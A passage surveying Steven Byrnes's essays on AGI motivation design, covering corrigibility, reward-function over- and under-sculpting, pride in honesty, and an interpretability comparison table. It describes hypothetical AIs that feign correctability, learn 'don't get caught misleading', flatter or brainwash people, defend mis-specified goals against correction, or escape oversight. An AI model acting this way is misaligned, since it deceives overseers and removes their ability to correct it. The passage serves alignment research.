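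One of Byrnes's readers explains why an aversion to certain acts may be fragile. Someone who dislikes the smell of a passage they walk through on the way to work has no objection to wearing a mask that filters it out. An aversion that responds only to the present situation gives them no reason to reject a plan that stops it from responding. A person who wanted never to be in such a passage would reject the mask, because they would still be in the passage. An AI with the corresponding attitude to deception would protect its honesty, but its designers would have to specify that attitude over whole courses of events. The same reader notes that researchers at MIRI looked for a motive that an AI would keep after reflecting on it, but that wouldn't lead the AI to protect its goals, and found this unexpectedly hard.

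The motive to be helpful and correctable is also hard to install by Byrnes's method. Programmers can find the neurons for human flourishing by showing the AI other people. But they would have to examine the AI while it was being sincerely helpful and correctable to find the neurons for "I am being sincerely helpful and correctable", and its behaviour looks the same when it is only pretending.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes also worries that an AI that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and that one that wants their eventual approval will brainwash them. An AI that takes pride in being helpful, as most people understand the word, will probably still flatter them, because few people find it helpful to be told repeatedly that they are wrong. Byrnes imagines an optimist replying that a flattering AI can still do useful work on tasks that people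 can check, but he doubts that any such task would be enough to protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs.

### Updating desires too little or too much

Whatever motive the designers choose, they must also decide how long training should keep changing it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that it is dangerous either to keep adjusting an AI's desires to fit its reward or to stop.

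If the adjustment of an AI's desires never stops, they will fit the reward function better and better, including its mistakes. An AI rewarded for positive feedback might eventually kidnap people's families to get it. If the adjustment stops, the AI's desires will still depend on concepts that keep changing as it learns, and nobody can predict what those desires will come to mean. The plan to give one concept a high valence and then protect it is an extreme case of stopping early.

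There may be no right moment to stop changes to an AI's desires. Byrnes expects an AI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before it learns "don't mislead people", because getting caught immediately affects how people react. Stopping early would then preserve the worse desire. An AI might also prevent further changes itself by avoiding experiences that would alter what it wants, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't come to want them. Whether this is good for its designers depends on what the AI wants at the time.

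Byrnes once thought that human compassion suggested a solution. He imagines being offered a cup of bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens, without anyone ever finding out. He wouldn't press it, but an AI that was rewarded whenever it wasn't caught would gradually learn to. In 2025 he argued that people learn what compassion is about when others are present, and that this learning pauses when they are alone, so they don't unlearn it. He withdrew part of this in his 2026 notes. He now thinks that pausing by itself produces phobias and caution, as when somebody never learns that garden spiders are harmless, and that he refuses to press the button because his brain's reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy.

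Byrnes's main worry about stopping early is that concepts change. He thinks people underestimate this danger because "flourishing" is close to a synonym for "good". They consult all their moral feelings when they judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing, so the concept seems to extend sensibly to new cases. An AI without those feelings has only a bundle of associations to go on. A reader replied that models such as Claude Opus already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases, and that people learn much of their morality from culture, since an ancient Egyptian might be appalled by ours. Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking about this wrongly. But he attributes the good behaviour of language models mainly to their imitation of people, and he expects later AI to depend on it less.

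The 2026 notes restate this problem as a dilemma and add a related one about values. Designers who fix a value such as "torture is bad" rule out moral growth and make the AI brittle, but if they fix no values, they can't predict what it will want.

Byrnes reports repeatedly rejecting a plan because of one half of a dilemma, then rejecting its replacement because of the other half. He points out that humanity faces the same choices with or without AI. He leans towards continued learning over fixing values in place, and he hopes the AI will use its own foresight to preserve what matters to it. If it does, its early goals are very important, because a forest agent with the wrong concept of a tree would use its foresight to preserve that concept too.

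### Pride in honesty

Byrnes's preferred plan is to build an AI that takes pride in finding out the truth and telling people about it. It would read everything, work out how the world might survive the arrival of more dangerous AIs, and discuss the options with people instead of acting alone. He says he expects the plan to fail, but the other plans he can think of seem worse to him.

He starts from two human drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. He thinks this drive alone would produce an AI that straps everybody to a table and gives them heroin. Approval Reward, the drive behind Alex's wish to live up to Hugh's standards, supports pride and also respect for what other people want, and should restrain Sympathy Reward.

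Byrnes describes two ways an AI could come to be proud of its honesty, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might admire people who know about wine and want to impress them. Or he might love the taste of wine, come to admire others who love it too, and so become proud of being like them. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AI because an AI that wants Hugh's approval can get it by seeming honest, which is easier to learn than being honest. He would instead start with an innate dislike of being confused and hope that it grows into pride in understanding things and explaining them clearly. He believes his own scruples developed this way.

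He also now has a better answer to the worry that honesty depends on the risk of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught even if the other person wouldn't mind. Yet annoying people hardly bothers him when he is confident that his opinion is right. So he fears failing by his own standard, and a very powerful AI could fear that too. This is one man's introspection, and he still thinks such pride survives great power only under the right conditions.

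Byrnes's imagined pessimist raises the nearest unblocked strategy again. An AI that wants people to feel bliss, and also wants to respect their customs, might slowly shift the customs until they permit a world of nothing but bliss. The optimist answers that an AI proud of its conduct would notice this pattern over the years and disapprove. The pessimist sees no guarantee that this disapproval would outweigh the AI's other motives. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't hopeless in principle, but that solving it would require finding the right strength for each drive, and nobody knows what those strengths are.

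He admits that no engineer would invent such a roundabout design from scratch. The AI may also care so much about the future that it escapes to deal with the danger on its own, or so little that it does the research badly. Even if its advice is right, people may ignore it. The plan does have one clear advantage for keeping an AI correctable. An AI that is proud of telling the truth would report its own faulty concept of a tree as soon as it understood that the trust meant something else, so the trust would know about the fault even if the AI objected to the correction.

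### What each design needs

Some of these designs work only if the AI wants the intended outcome, some only if a judge can recognize it, and several only if both are true.

| Design | What it depends on | What it needs from interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| High valence for one concept | The AI wants the outcome | Finding the concept, and telling it from similar ones, before the AI can hide its thoughts |
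| Redirecting a search | The AI wants the outcome | Finding both the concept and the search, precisely enough to rewire them |
| Scoring plans by the current reward function | A reward function that judges the state of the world correctly | Checking that the trained network plans in this way |
| Deferring because of uncertainty | The AI wants what people want, and people judge its proposals well | Checking that the AI still has real doubts |
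| A desire to be corrected | The AI wants to act in certain ways, and people notice what needs correcting | Telling sincere cooperation from pretence |
| Pride in honesty | The AI wants to tell the truth, and people judge its advice well | Probably labelling the AI's concepts of human emotions, so that rewards can refer to them |

Designs that edit a goal directly need the most capable interpretability tools, because a partly correct edit may leave the AI with a goal that it will then defend. Wentworth's critic preferred schemes such as debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, partly because these can use much weaker tools. If researchers can tell only that certain neurons are active, one debater can still point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, though that information wouldn't be enough to redirect the AI's search. But the judge must be able to follow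 the argument in every debate for as long as people rely on the method. Byrnes adds that the debaters may care more about escaping, or about pleasing the judge, than about winning.
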